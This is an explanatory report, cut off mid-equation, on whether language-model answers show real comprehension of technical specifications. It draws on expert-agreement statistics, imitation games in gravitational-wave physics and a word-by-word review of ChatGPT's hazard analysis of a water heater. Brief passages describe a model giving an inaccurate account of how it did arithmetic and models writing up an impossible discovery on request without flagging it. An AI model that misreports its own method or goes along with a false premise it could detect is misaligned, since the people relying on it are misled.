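# Whether language model answers show real comprehension of technical specifications and domains

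## What expert agreement could show about comprehension

People use large language models to answer technical questions, such as how a network protocol recovers from a lost message, which setting on a chip starts a timer, or what could go wrong in a heating system. Specialists who read the answers often become convinced that the model understands the subject. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about whether it does, and about how much a specialist's approval can prove. An expert may approve an answer because it fits that kind of system in general, even though some detail is wrong for the particular system in question.

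Queloz and Beckmann (2026) recount an example in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*. Claude, a language model from the AI company Anthropic, was asked how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95. It described the schoolbook procedure of adding the ones, carrying, and adding the tens. Inspection of its internal computation showed that it had used a different method. One pathway used stored associations between addition problems and their answers to put the sum somewhere near 92, while another used only the final digits to fix the last digit as 5. Together they gave 95. Any teacher would accept Claude's explanation as a correct way to add, but could not tell from grading the arithmetic that Claude had added differently.

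A technical specification is a document that states exactly how a particular system must behave, such as a communication standard, a chip manual or a set of requirements. A domain is a whole field of technical knowledge with its own concepts, practices and experts, such as hazard analysis or gravitational-wave detection. A claim is grounded when a reader can trace it to a specific detail of the system or document it is about, and that detail agrees with the claim. A claim is ungrounded when it fits systems of that kind in general, but the details of the particular system contradict it or don't support it.

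Suppose a model states that a certain chip's watchdog (a timer that restarts the chip when its software hangs) is off until the programmer turns it on. This is true of many chips. But if this chip's manual says the watchdog runs from startup, the claim is ungrounded, and an engineer who has spent ten years working with chips whose watchdog is off by default may well accept it.

In this report, comprehension means the ability to draw correct and consistent conclusions from a specification or a body of knowledge, including in cases new to the model. This is close to what *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) calls functional understanding, roughly "the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks", as opposed to the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. The definition deliberately leaves open whether a model experiences anything, and it can be tested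 by changing one value in the specification and checking whether the model's conclusions change as they should. A single grounded claim doesn't show comprehension, because a model can copy a correct sentence from a manual and still draw the wrong conclusions from it.

### Two things called expert agreement

"The experts agreed" can mean that they agreed with the model, judging that its answers are right or that the system behind them understands the subject (referred to here as expert approval). It can also mean that the experts agreed with one another, reaching the same verdicts on the same answers, which statisticians call inter-rater agreement. Inter-rater agreement can be perfect without any expert approval, as when five engineers all reject an answer.

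Raw percentages flatter a pair of judges, because two people who approve most of what they read will often coincide by luck. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items on which the two judges gave the same verdict. Chance agreement is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each judge gave as many approvals and rejections as before but assigned them to items at random. Kappa is 1 when the judges always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

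In a hypothetical review, two engineers each judge 100 model answers about a protocol. Both approve 60, both reject 30, and they disagree on the other ten, with each approving five. Observed agreement is 0.90. Each engineer approved 65 answers, so chance agreement is 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.545, and kappa is 0.355 / 0.455, or 0.78. By a common convention, this is "substantial" agreement. If a colleague then checks the specification and finds that 20 of the 60 jointly approved answers give a wrong value, kappa is still 0.78, because it is calculated only from the two engineers' judgments.

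A high kappa makes it unlikely that the judges were guessing or that each applied a private standard. But they could still share a blind spot, especially if they are specialists who learned from the same textbooks and are reading the same confident prose. For example, both engineers might hold the same assumption about watchdogs.

Kappa can also be low when little is wrong with the judges. If the two engineers both approve 90 answers, never both reject one, and split on ten as before, they still agree 90% of the time. But chance agreement is now 0.905, so kappa drops to about −0.05. Models whose answers nearly always look right produce lopsided tables like this, so anyone comparing kappas across studies needs to know how many answers the judges approved in each.

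### Three views of what comprehension is

How much either kind of agreement matters depends on how one defines comprehension. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) notes that "understanding" has no agreed, rigorous definition, and that a machine may have it under one definition but not another. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) write that the field "remains deeply divided" in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook on models that take actions as well as produce text.

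Some people hold that comprehension is dependable performance. The best-known ancestor of this view is Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to replace the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether a human judge can tell a machine from a person in written conversation. On this view, a model comprehends a specification if it dependably draws the right consequences from it, in unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones, and nothing more is required. The evidence needed is a large sample of the model's behaviour, varied enough that success on the sample makes success elsewhere likely. An expert's approval of one answer is a sample of one, and its value depends on whether the expert checked that the answer was correct.

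A related position treats performance as evidence of a mental capacity without equating the two. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) take this position on general intelligence, which is broader than comprehension of a manual. Johnson, writing for the University of California, describes their approach as a series of increasingly demanding tiers, like those people already use to judge one another. The first tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second covers olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third covers revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. On this account, frontier models already meet the first two tiers.

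People trust a colleague's reading of a technical standard without inspecting her brain, which makes it appealing to judge models the same way. The practice works for people because their abilities tend to occur together, so someone who can explain a procedure can usually carry it out. Whether models' abilities occur together in the same way is an empirical question, and for that reason some researchers argue that exams made for people may not test models at all.

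Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system cannot learn meaning from text alone, however well it appears to perform. They define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent, which lies outside language and which someone can use e to evoke. To understand an expression is to recover i from e. A system trained only to predict strings is given many expressions but never the intents, so its training data hold no signal from which it could learn the pairing, and more text would not add one.

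"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages over an underwater telegraph cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies from statistical patterns, then cuts the line and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", and A may well be content with that. But when a bear attacks A, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

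The catapult example in Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment is more relevant to expert approval than the bear example. A accepts the reply about the catapult only because "A does all the work in attributing meaning to O's response" (O is the octopus). An engineer can do the same with a vague sentence about a timeout, filling in the mechanism she already knows and approving a better answer than the one on the screen.

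A second thought experiment is closer to technical documents. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the well-formed Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub, without a compiler or any example inputs or outputs, and then asked to execute a program. They concede that the test is ridiculous and say that this is their point, since anyone who has learned what Java means can execute a program, but the form of the code does not contain that meaning. They also consider the objection that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs. They reply that a learner equipped to recognise those tests has partial access to something beyond form.

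So they would accept evidence of comprehension only if the system succeeds at tasks that connect words to something other than words (running the program, picking out the object, building the catapult) and its training included some such connection. Researchers in this debate also call this connection "grounding", which can cause confusion. In the sense defined above, a claim can be grounded in a chip manual even if the model that produced it has never had contact with a chip.

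The replies that van Duijn and colleagues collect are stronger for some subjects than for others. One reply is that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts, and that text contains those relations. This seems weak for "coconut" but rather strong for "prime number", or for a protocol's retransmission timer, which a standard defines almost entirely by its relations to messages, states and other timers. Another reply is that people can refer to distant galaxies they have never perceived because they belong to a community whose words have a history of use, and that a model trained on the community's writing may be able to refer to them for the same reason.

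The argument also fits current systems less well than it fitted those of 2020. Bender and Koller were writing about models trained only to predict strings, such as BERT and GPT-2. Many models now take in images and sound, and agents (models that act through software tools) write code, run it and check whether it fails. Van Duijn and colleagues think this weakens the octopus argument's premise. They add that the feedback still reaches the model mostly as text, and that it changes the model's stored parameters only if developers later train on the record of what the agent did. They know of no test of whether acting in this way alters a model's internal representations.

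**Internal workings.** The remaining view is that comprehension depends on what happens inside the model. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) treat understanding as grasping connections, and they look for structures inside models that could make those connections. In their account, a model has conceptual understanding when one internal representation unifies many descriptions of the same thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding when links between such representations record facts and keep up with changes. It has principled understanding when a compact mechanism computes the answers to a whole class of problems, replacing answers the model had stored case by case.

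Queloz and Beckmann's 2026 paper gives the most precise current version of this view. It holds that a model understands what it is doing in a given case when its output comes from "sound circuitry" for the task. Sound circuitry is internal machinery whose structure approximately preserves the relevant dependencies in the domain, and which would produce correspondingly reliable answers if it governed the computation. The model must have this machinery, the case must activate it, and the machinery must then be applied correctly and control the final output. It can consist of more than one mechanism, so the two crude pathways that add 36 and 59 can jointly count as sound, even though the model's explanation of them was wrong.

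Expert approval of an answer cannot show how the model reached it. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a short description of a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom to ask about, and the model's leading answer was "visual disturbances". A doctor would approve of that answer whether it came directly from words that tend to occur together in medical writing or through a representation of preeclampsia, the pregnancy disorder that these signs suggest. The researchers traced which internal features activated which and found the route through preeclampsia. When they suppressed the preeclampsia feature, the leading answer changed to "decreased appetite", which fits a rival diagnosis. It took an intervention on the model to tell the two routes apart, and the result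 covers only one prompt.

Good answers can also come from an unreliable method. In another experiment that Queloz and Beckmann describe, a version of GPT-2 reliably classified film reviews as positive or negative, partly by relying on the actors' names, and swapping in a different name often flipped the verdict. A model can also represent its domain accurately and still answer poorly. One trained on taxi routes in Manhattan made impossible moves when researchers forced it into detours, and its critics concluded that it had not recovered the street map. Later inspection found a faithful map inside the model and traced the errors to the mechanism that located the taxi on it.

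Holders of this view want a demonstration that a relevant internal structure exists and that changing it changes the output. Van Duijn and colleagues agree that interventions give the strongest evidence for claims about a model's cognition, but they report that little such evidence exists. Interventions require access to a model's parameters, so most of the work is limited to small models and narrow tasks, and almost none has been done on agents. The internal view may well be right as a definition of comprehension, but it is not yet much use for deciding whether a frontier model has comprehended a long mobile-network standard. For now, that decision has to rely on outside checks of the model's answers.

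In 2022, language researchers were about evenly split on whether a model could learn to understand language from text alone. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) reports answers from 327 active authors in the field, about 5% of those eligible, who were surveyed in May and June of that year. Of those who took a side, 51% agreed that some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". The statement was about models that could exist one day, and respondents used their own definitions of "understand". Agreement rose to 67% for models with access to images or other data from the world.

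The even split may partly reflect who answered the survey. In the United States, 61% of respondents agreed that a text-only model could understand language, compared with 31% in Europe. Americans were also overrepresented, making up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's main association. A less well-known result is more relevant to expert approval. Only 36% of respondents agreed that text-only benchmarks could, even in principle, measure how well a model understands language. Some respondents evidently thought that a model could learn to understand language from text, but that nobody could establish this from text alone.

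### How much an expert's approval should move a belief

Whichever view one holds, approval is a piece of evidence, and ordinary probability gives its weight. Let "comprehension" stand for a definite claim, say that the model can draw correct consequences from one protocol's rules about timers, in configurations the document does not spell out. Then:

P(comprehension | approval) / P(no comprehension | approval) = [P(comprehension) / P(no comprehension)] × [P(approval | comprehension) / P(approval | no comprehension)]

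The first bracket is the odds that the model comprehends, before anyone asks the expert. The second is the likelihood ratio, the only term that depends on the expert's verdict. If the expert, however eminent, would approve a model that comprehends nothing as often as one that comprehends, the ratio is 1 and the approval is not evidence of comprehension.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is initially a 50% chance that the model comprehends the timer rules. Suppose also that the expert would approve the answer 90% of the time if it came from a model that comprehends them, and 60% of the time if it was a fluent answer from a model that doesn't. The expert's approval then multiplies the odds of comprehension by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. This raises the odds from 1 to 1.5, and the probability from 50% to 60%.

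Even an expert who approved every answer from a comprehending model would raise the ratio only to 1 / 0.6, about 1.67, and the probability to 62.5%. These figures depend almost entirely on the 60%, the rate at which experts approve answers produced without comprehension. Researchers have measured how often specialists miss errors in AI claims, and that rate deserves more attention than the specialists' credentials.

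A rejection from an expert like this one is more informative than an approval. The same expert rejects 10% of the answers from a comprehending model and 40% of the answers from a model that doesn't comprehend, a ratio of 0.25, so a rejection would lower the probability that the model comprehends from 50% to 20%.

If a second expert of the same ability also approves, her approval adds less evidence than the first, because both experts are reading the same text. If the first approved an empty answer because it used the right terms in the right order, the second may approve it for the same reason. Multiplying the odds by 1.5 again, which would give odds of 2.25 and a probability of 69%, would be correct only if the two verdicts were independent given whether the model comprehends. Suppose instead that, after a first approval, the second expert approves 95% of the time when the model comprehends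 and 90% of the time when it does not. The two experts would then agree very consistently, but the second approval would multiply the odds by only about 1.06, raising the probability from 60% to just over 61%.

Testers can also use a check that does not depend on how the answer reads. They change a timer value in the specification, work out for themselves what must follow, and ask the model. If a model that comprehends the specification passes 90% of the time and one that does not passes 10% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds of comprehension by 9. After the first expert's approval, a pass would raise those odds from 1.5 to 13.5, and the probability from 60% to 93%.

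Other checks provide evidence in the same way. Testers can insert errors on purpose, so that they know the right verdict in advance, and include correct passages as controls to expose a judge or a model that objects to everything. They can also run the code, simulate the system, or ask the people who maintain it to investigate. None of these checks fully rules out a lucky pass. A model may have seen the test case in training, or found the answer by a shortcut that fails on the next configuration, so the definition of comprehension requires cases the model has not seen.

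The second expert could also have checked the model's answer independently without a machine, by working out the timeout from the specification before she looked at it.

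## Physicists questioning a sociologist and language models about gravitational waves

An expert who sets the questions has an advantage over one who only reads the answers, because she can ask about things that a fluent outsider would probably get wrong. Gravitational-wave physicists have twice questioned a sociologist this way, and the sociologist did about as well as their colleagues. More recently, two physicists questioned ChatGPT in the same way, but with much easier questions.

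Accelerating masses, such as two black holes circling each other, send out ripples in spacetime called gravitational waves. LIGO, an American observatory, looks for them with interferometers. Each one splits a laser beam, sends the halves down two perpendicular four-kilometre arms, and compares the light when it returns. A passing wave usually changes the lengths of the two arms by different amounts, and the interferometer detects this difference.

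### Fluency without practice

The sociologist Harry Collins first interviewed gravitational-wave physicists in 1972. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016), he writes that he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. But from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he spent more time with these physicists than with his fellow sociologists, and he found that he could talk physics with them reasonably well over lunch. He named this ability interactional expertise, as distinct from contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work itself.

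Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, base the idea of interactional expertise on separating language from practice. A community needs both, since people wouldn't talk about tennis if nobody played it. But they hold that an individual can acquire the community's understanding from its talk alone, given years of conversation with people who do the work. Much of what specialists convey in these conversations is tacit, meaning that nobody has written it down. The boldest version of their claim, the "strong interactional hypothesis", is that a person with only interactional expertise can, in principle, become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They call this a conjecture and accept that it may be false.

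The standard is higher than it sounds. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, then LIGO's director, about whether a 40-metre prototype had taught the team enough about noise to justify building the full-size instruments. Barish said the prototype was already quiet enough and the extra length would supply the remaining sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, a technique that builds up the laser light and that the large instruments would need. It had not, and Barish conceded that a new configuration could bring new noise, although he thought this would be an engineering problem rather than a fundamental one. Someone who had only memorised a good popular book would probably not have thought to ask about power recycling.

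### The two games

Collins and Evans test for interactional expertise with an imitation game, the parlour game from which Turing developed his test. A judge from some group puts written questions to hidden respondents and tries to tell which of them belong to the group and which are pretending. Blind people pretending to be sighted do much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Collins attributes this to the fact that blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, while few sighted people have spent much time talking with blind people.

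In the first gravitational-wave game, a physicist in the field wrote seven questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them. One question was whether a radio wave could have the same effect as a gravitational wave on an interferometer whose end mirrors carried opposite electric charges. Nine other physicists in the field then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven could not tell which was his, and two took him for the physicist. UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) gives the same count. Some retellings report a better result for Collins. In *Another hoax in physics?* (Rivelles, 2006), for example, seven of the nine judges choose him.

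The organisers had removed some obvious ways to identify Collins by banning mathematical questions and personal ones (such as who had supervised the respondent's doctorate) and editing the answers to hide differences of style. The game also compared only two respondents and included nobody who plainly lacked the expertise. Seven judges were undecided, which could mean that Collins understood the physics or that the questions were too easy to distinguish a physicist from a well-read outsider.

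The second game, in 2015, dealt with that problem. A Cardiff physicist wrote eight new questions. One was how a tenfold increase in laser power would change an interferometer's sensitivity at different frequencies. A good answer has to explain that more light steadies the reading at high frequencies but also pushes the mirrors about more, which reduces sensitivity at low ones. The respondents were three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, Collins, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers read the 72 answers in random order and gave each between 1 point ("does not know GW physics") and 4 ("knows GW physics"), so each respondent could score at most 32.

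| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

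This is the best evidence for expert questioning. The specialists put Collins two points behind their colleagues and well ahead of everyone else. They gave the astronomers, who had attended seminars on gravitational waves, an average of only 2.4 points per answer, not far above "unconvincing". The two social scientists unconnected to the subject gave all four groups nearly the same mark. So when the questions are hard, specialists can recognise an answer that only sounds right, which people outside the field mostly can't do.

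Few people took part, though, and physicists from other fields disagreed. Collins later asked two from another university, one in optics and one in particle physics, to mark the same answers. One gave 25 to the gravitational-wave physicists and only 19 to Collins, about what he gave the outsiders. The other's marks were close to random. Collins found the first result puzzling and suspected that style had influenced it.

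Collins also made a mistake, not apparent from his total score, on a question about what noise a detector avoids by being underground. He was thinking of the changing gravitational pull of air masses as the wind moves them, which a shallow tunnel would reduce. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since concluded that the main problem is tiny seismic ripples in the Earth's surface, which require a much deeper site. When Collins marked the physicists' answers, he thought they were wrong, and he discovered his error only after many inquiries. His score of 25 out of 32 is a fair measure of his knowledge of the field, but it doesn't establish whether any one of his claims was correct.

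### ChatGPT's marks on standard questions

In *Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026), physicists marked answers from ChatGPT 5.1, an OpenAI model of late 2025. Two of the authors, Hartmut Grote and Patrick Sutton, are physics professors at Cardiff, and they drew up the questions. The expert markers scored each answer out of ten, where 10 meant scientifically correct and 0 wholly incorrect or misleading. These are the marks for the six questions about gravitational waves:

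| Question | First physicist | Second physicist |
|---|---|---|
| Do gravitational waves exist? | 7 | 9 |
| What are gravitational waves? | 7 | 9 |
| Can gravitational waves be detected? | 8 | 9 |
| Have gravitational waves been detected? | 7 | 6 |
| Has LIGO detected gravitational waves? | 8 | 7 |
| Are there other detection methods? | 8 | 10 |

The averages are 7.5 and 8.3. The model did about equally well on five questions about the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, with marks between 6 and 10. When the team gave the model ten fringe papers on gravitational waves as reference material and told it to treat them as authoritative, its answers were just as fluent, but the physicists marked them between 0 and 2.

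These marks are good, but the questions were much easier than the eight from 2015. Anyone who has read an encyclopaedia article can say that gravitational waves exist and that LIGO has detected some, and no question on the list requires working out a consequence that the article leaves out. This weakness is common in tests that experts write. *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* (2026), a benchmark study in fusion physics, warns that such questions can lean towards established knowledge and away from areas where the science is uncertain.

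The physicists did not compare the model's answers with those of a hidden colleague, as they would have in an imitation game, so there is no way to know what a person would have scored. The first physicist gave no score above 8, which may reflect the quality of the answers or just how he marks.

### A breathing wave and an impossible star

Collins also wrote two stranger prompts, which the team gave to panels of language models. The first was about a symmetrical "breathing" wave. In Einstein's theory, a gravitational wave stretches space in one direction while squeezing it at right angles to that, then does the reverse. If such a wave arrives from overhead with its stretching lined up with the arms of an interferometer, one arm grows as the other shrinks. A breathing wave, which some rival theories of gravity allow, would expand and contract space equally in every direction at right angles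 to its path.

Whether LIGO could register one depends on where it comes from. Let n_x and n_y be the components of the wave's direction of travel along the two arms, and let h be its strength. The detector's output is then

½ h (n_y² − n_x²)

A wave from directly overhead changes both arms' lengths together, so the output is zero. A wave travelling along one arm changes only the other arm's length, so the output has size h/2. The answer "It can't be detected" is therefore correct for a wave from overhead and wrong for most other directions.

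Collins and colleagues found the models' answers bland. Most described how LIGO-type detectors work, some concluded that the wave would not be detectable, and some made suggestions that no one who had worked with the instrument would make. These suggestions didn't allow for the immobility of a large interferometer, whose arms are kilometres of fixed vacuum tube. They also didn't allow for physicists not knowing in advance when a wave will arrive or from where, which means they wouldn't know where to point a detector even if it could turn.

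The other prompt described a LIGO detection of a neutron star of 10 solar masses spiralling into a black hole of 1,000 solar masses, with astronomers searching for the expected burst of light and other radiation, and requested a write-up suitable for a physics journal. Only one or two models flagged the neutron star as a problem. The pressure of a neutron star's dense matter supports it against gravity, but above roughly 2.5 solar masses that pressure is too weak and the star collapses, so an object of 10 solar masses would be a black hole.

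None of the models noticed a second problem, which is that LIGO could not have seen this system. Heavier pairs orbit more slowly at the end, and for a black hole that is not spinning, the waves from the last stable orbit have a frequency of about

f ≈ 4,400 Hz / M

where M is the total mass in solar masses. With M at 1,010, that gives a little over 4 Hz. LIGO registers very little below 10 to 20 Hz, because motion of the ground swamps the signal. (A rapidly spinning black hole would raise the frequency, so the objection is slightly less absolute than the authors make it.) LIGO's analysts also work out the masses by comparing the data with a bank of predicted waveforms. Collins and colleagues point out that the bank has no waveform for so heavy a system, so the analysts could not have obtained the masses in the announcement.

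The prompt contains a third mistake that is missing from the paper's list. A neutron star falling into a black hole gives off a bright burst only if the black hole's gravity tears it apart while it is still outside. A black hole of 1,000 solar masses has a radius of about 3,000 km, but its gravity could tear apart a compact star of 10 solar masses only within about 60 km of the centre. The star would therefore fall in whole, leaving no debris to look for.

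### How much the odd prompts prove

The study doesn't establish that a model that scores 8 out of 10 on textbook questions fails when asked something new. Collins and colleagues describe the side tests in a single paragraph of their introduction, where they quote only the second prompt and don't mark the answers. They don't name the models either, so ChatGPT 5.1 may or may not have been among them. They also report no human answers to either prompt, and the astronomers who struggled in 2015 might have missed the frequency problem too.

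The response to the black-hole prompt is also hard to interpret because the prompt presents a discovery as fact and asks for a paper about it. A model may contain the information that neutron stars cannot reach 10 solar masses and still write the paper, because it has learned to do as users ask. To separate ignorance from compliance, someone would have to ask the model directly, "Can a neutron star have ten times the mass of the Sun?", and compare the two answers. If the model answers correctly but still writes the paper, it has the fact but does not apply it unprompted. That would also be a failure of comprehension, and it might be worse than ignorance for an engineer relying on the model.

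Newer models may well do better on puzzles of this kind. Collins himself expects them to, but does not think this would show better reasoning. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, argue that models seem to get cleverer mainly because people write down more solutions for them to absorb. Their example is the Monty Hall problem, in which a car is behind one of three doors and goats are behind the other two. The contestant picks a door, the host opens another to reveal a goat, and switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning the car. In 2023 Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still advised switching. Later versions got this right. Collins and Thorne presume this was because people had discussed Fraser's puzzle online or because developers had corrected the answer by hand.

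In April 2025 they tested the idea with a new version of the game, played by survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 models advised switching to get the car. They received 14 human replies and kept the ten that addressed the puzzle and gave reasons. All ten raised the possibility that a goat would now be worth more than a car. Two of the ten got the probabilities wrong, which none of the models did.

This argument's weak point is that it fits almost any outcome. If a model fails a puzzle and then solves it a year later, the argument can explain both results by assuming that someone wrote about the puzzle in between. Only puzzles that are new each time can show whether a model is reasoning better or just has more text to draw on, and the paper's one informal result of that kind counts against the argument. Collins tried a version with ordinary doors in which the goats defecate on their way into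 the boxes, leaving a trail. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle".

### Whether passing shows more than talk

Collins has always maintained that his first game was not a hoax and that it demonstrated "genuine understanding". If comprehension means drawing correct consequences in new cases, he has a good claim to it. Answering the laser-power question takes more than repeating the right vocabulary, and the exchange with Barish required him to see a gap in an argument as he heard it. It is hard to say what understanding those points would involve beyond being able to do this reliably.

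In *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, the reviewer objected to the games' ban on mathematics. An experimental gravitational-wave physicist whom he consulted told him that mathematics was central to the work. The reviewer would also rather trust a physicist from another field to referee a paper than a sociologist who had passed the game. The astronomers' poor scores in 2015 do not necessarily count against him, because a referee can calculate and look things up, while the game tested people on what they could explain without mathematics.

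The 2.5-solar-mass limit in the black-hole prompt is the sort of thing one picks up in conversation. Collins evidently picked up the frequency problem that way too, but someone who has never heard of it can still find it with one line of arithmetic. Talk and understanding are hard to distinguish when the question is qualitative and specialists discuss the topic, but they can be distinguished when the answer has to be worked out and nobody has yet stated it. *faking versus making*, an essay by Daniel Davies, makes a similar point: even if there is no sharp line between the two kinds of expertise, someone who is faking sometimes gets found out. Davies expects the difference to matter less in mathematics and more in fields where experts disagree and accepted results are later overturned.

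One way to look for such cases is to have a system do the scientific work itself. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (2026) has AI agents reproduce published astronomy papers from start to finish and measures whether they recover the steps that the papers leave unstated. This is a much closer test of contributory expertise than asking whether gravitational waves exist.

Because of how language models learn, Collins does not give them the credit he claims for himself. Experts form their judgements in conversation within small, closed groups, and Collins and Thorne argue that models are trained only on the part that someone eventually writes down. This is plausible for most training data, but the limit may not be permanent. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), models extracted tacit knowledge from records of experts' conversations,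 and this knowledge improved later answers more than the experts' own explanations did. The result supports Collins's view that expert talk contains knowledge the experts can't easily state, and it suggests that a model with access to the talk can use some of that knowledge.

The imitation game tests how well someone answers, regardless of how they learned. The strong interactional hypothesis is about performance judged through language alone, so a model that matched the physicists in the game would meet the same standard that Collins met. The eight questions from 2015 are no longer suitable because they have been public for a decade and a model could have seen them in training. A fair repeat would need new questions, a current model's answers shuffled among those of gravitational-wave physicists and astronomers outside that field, and markers who did not know which were which.

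## Hazard analysis of a water heater, reviewed word by word

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, asked ChatGPT how a water heater could become dangerous, and then judged every word of its answers. This is a much finer measure than the Cardiff physicists used. They gave each of ChatGPT's answers one mark out of ten, and a reader can't tell from a 7 which sentences were wrong.

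### STPA, with the heater as the example

Hazard analysis identifies how a system could hurt people or destroy something they value, preferably before anyone builds it. Traditional methods start with components that break, while System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of Nancy Leveson's work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with how the system is controlled. According to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), STPA is based on the premise that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with parts that each work as designed but interact unsafely. For example, a water heater can scald somebody while correctly following its controller's commands.

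The standard guide is the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018). The method has four steps:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome people want to avoid, such as a burn. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough, such as water leaving the tank at more than 90 °C.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This is a diagram of the controllers, the things they control, the commands that pass between them (control actions) and the feedback that returns. Here the controller sends an "enable" signal to the heater, and a thermometer reports the temperature.
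3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** A command can cause a hazard because the controller doesn't give it, because the controller gives it when it shouldn't, because it comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long. Analysts work through these possibilities using stock wordings called guide phrases, such as "not provided" and "applied too long".
4. **Find the loss scenarios.** These explain how an unsafe control action could come about. If the thermometer reads low, for example, the controller will keep the heater on for too long.

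Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. Engineers would like a language model to do the analysis because the number of cases grows so quickly. STPA is also a decent test of comprehension, because its guide phrases generate questions about dull combinations that no textbook discusses, and the answers depend on how the particular system is connected.

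### Seventy-eight questions about a tank

Diemert and Weber drew three versions of the heater. In the simplest, water flows through a tank at a steady rate while a controller switches the heater on and off to hold a set temperature. The harder versions add valves on the inlet and outlet, and a second feedback loop in the plant, such as a heat exchanger.

They described each version to ChatGPT in short, fixed sentence patterns covering the parts, the connections, the assumptions and the "dangerous event", a term they used because ChatGPT might have learned other definitions of "hazard". They also had to state that there were no other dangerous events, because in trial runs without that sentence ChatGPT brought up others, such as the water freezing.

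Then they formed questions by combining each control action with each dangerous event and six guide phrases, leaving out the ones about order. One question was whether the controller "providing the enable signal too early to the Heater" could heat the water above 90 °C. They asked 78 questions and kept ChatGPT's first reply to each.

Each analyst put every word into one of three categories. Text was correct and useful if it helped settle the question or gave a credible reason, correct but not useful if it was true but irrelevant or repeated, and incorrect if it was false, illogical or misleading. The percentages below come from their word counts.

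| Version of the heater | Questions | Correct and useful | Correct but not useful | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 420 words (49%) | 343 words (40%) | 93 words (11%) |
| Middle | 28 | 1,461 words (44%) | 1,296 words (39%) | 553 words (17%) |
| Most complex | 44 | 1,430 words (28%) | 1,832 words (36%) | 1,828 words (36%) |

The incorrect share more than triples, while the useful share falls from about half to little more than a quarter. The share of true but useless text hardly changes. Some of that text was advice that applies to any heater, such as monitoring the temperature and having safety mechanisms. So ChatGPT apparently produced filler at about the same rate regardless of the system, and its errors replaced useful statements about the specific heater.

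Diemert and Weber found a statistically significant rise in errors at each step, but their test treats every word as a separate observation. They mostly coded whole sentences, and all the words for the simplest version come from six answers. It is safer to count by answer, which gives an average of 15.5 incorrect words per answer for the simplest version, 19.8 for the middle one and 41.5 for the most complex. Given the spread the paper reports, the first increase is about half a standard error and could easily be due to chance. The second is about 2.8 standard errors and is probably not due to chance.

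The harder versions also included new kinds of questions, about valves as well as heaters, and valve questions may be harder to answer. Asking the same six heater questions about all three versions would have distinguished between the two explanations.

### The inlet valve

For the most complex version, Diemert and Weber asked ChatGPT whether opening the inlet valve too early could push the outgoing water past 90 °C. ChatGPT correctly answered no. In the description of the simplest version, incoming water is between 5 and 60 °C. If the same limits applied here, adding more water could only cool a tank that was close to 90 °C.

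ChatGPT's reason, however, was that the valve "does not affect the temperature of the water flowing out of the tank". It does. When the flow is steady, and ignoring heat lost through the walls,

T_out = T_in + P / (c q)

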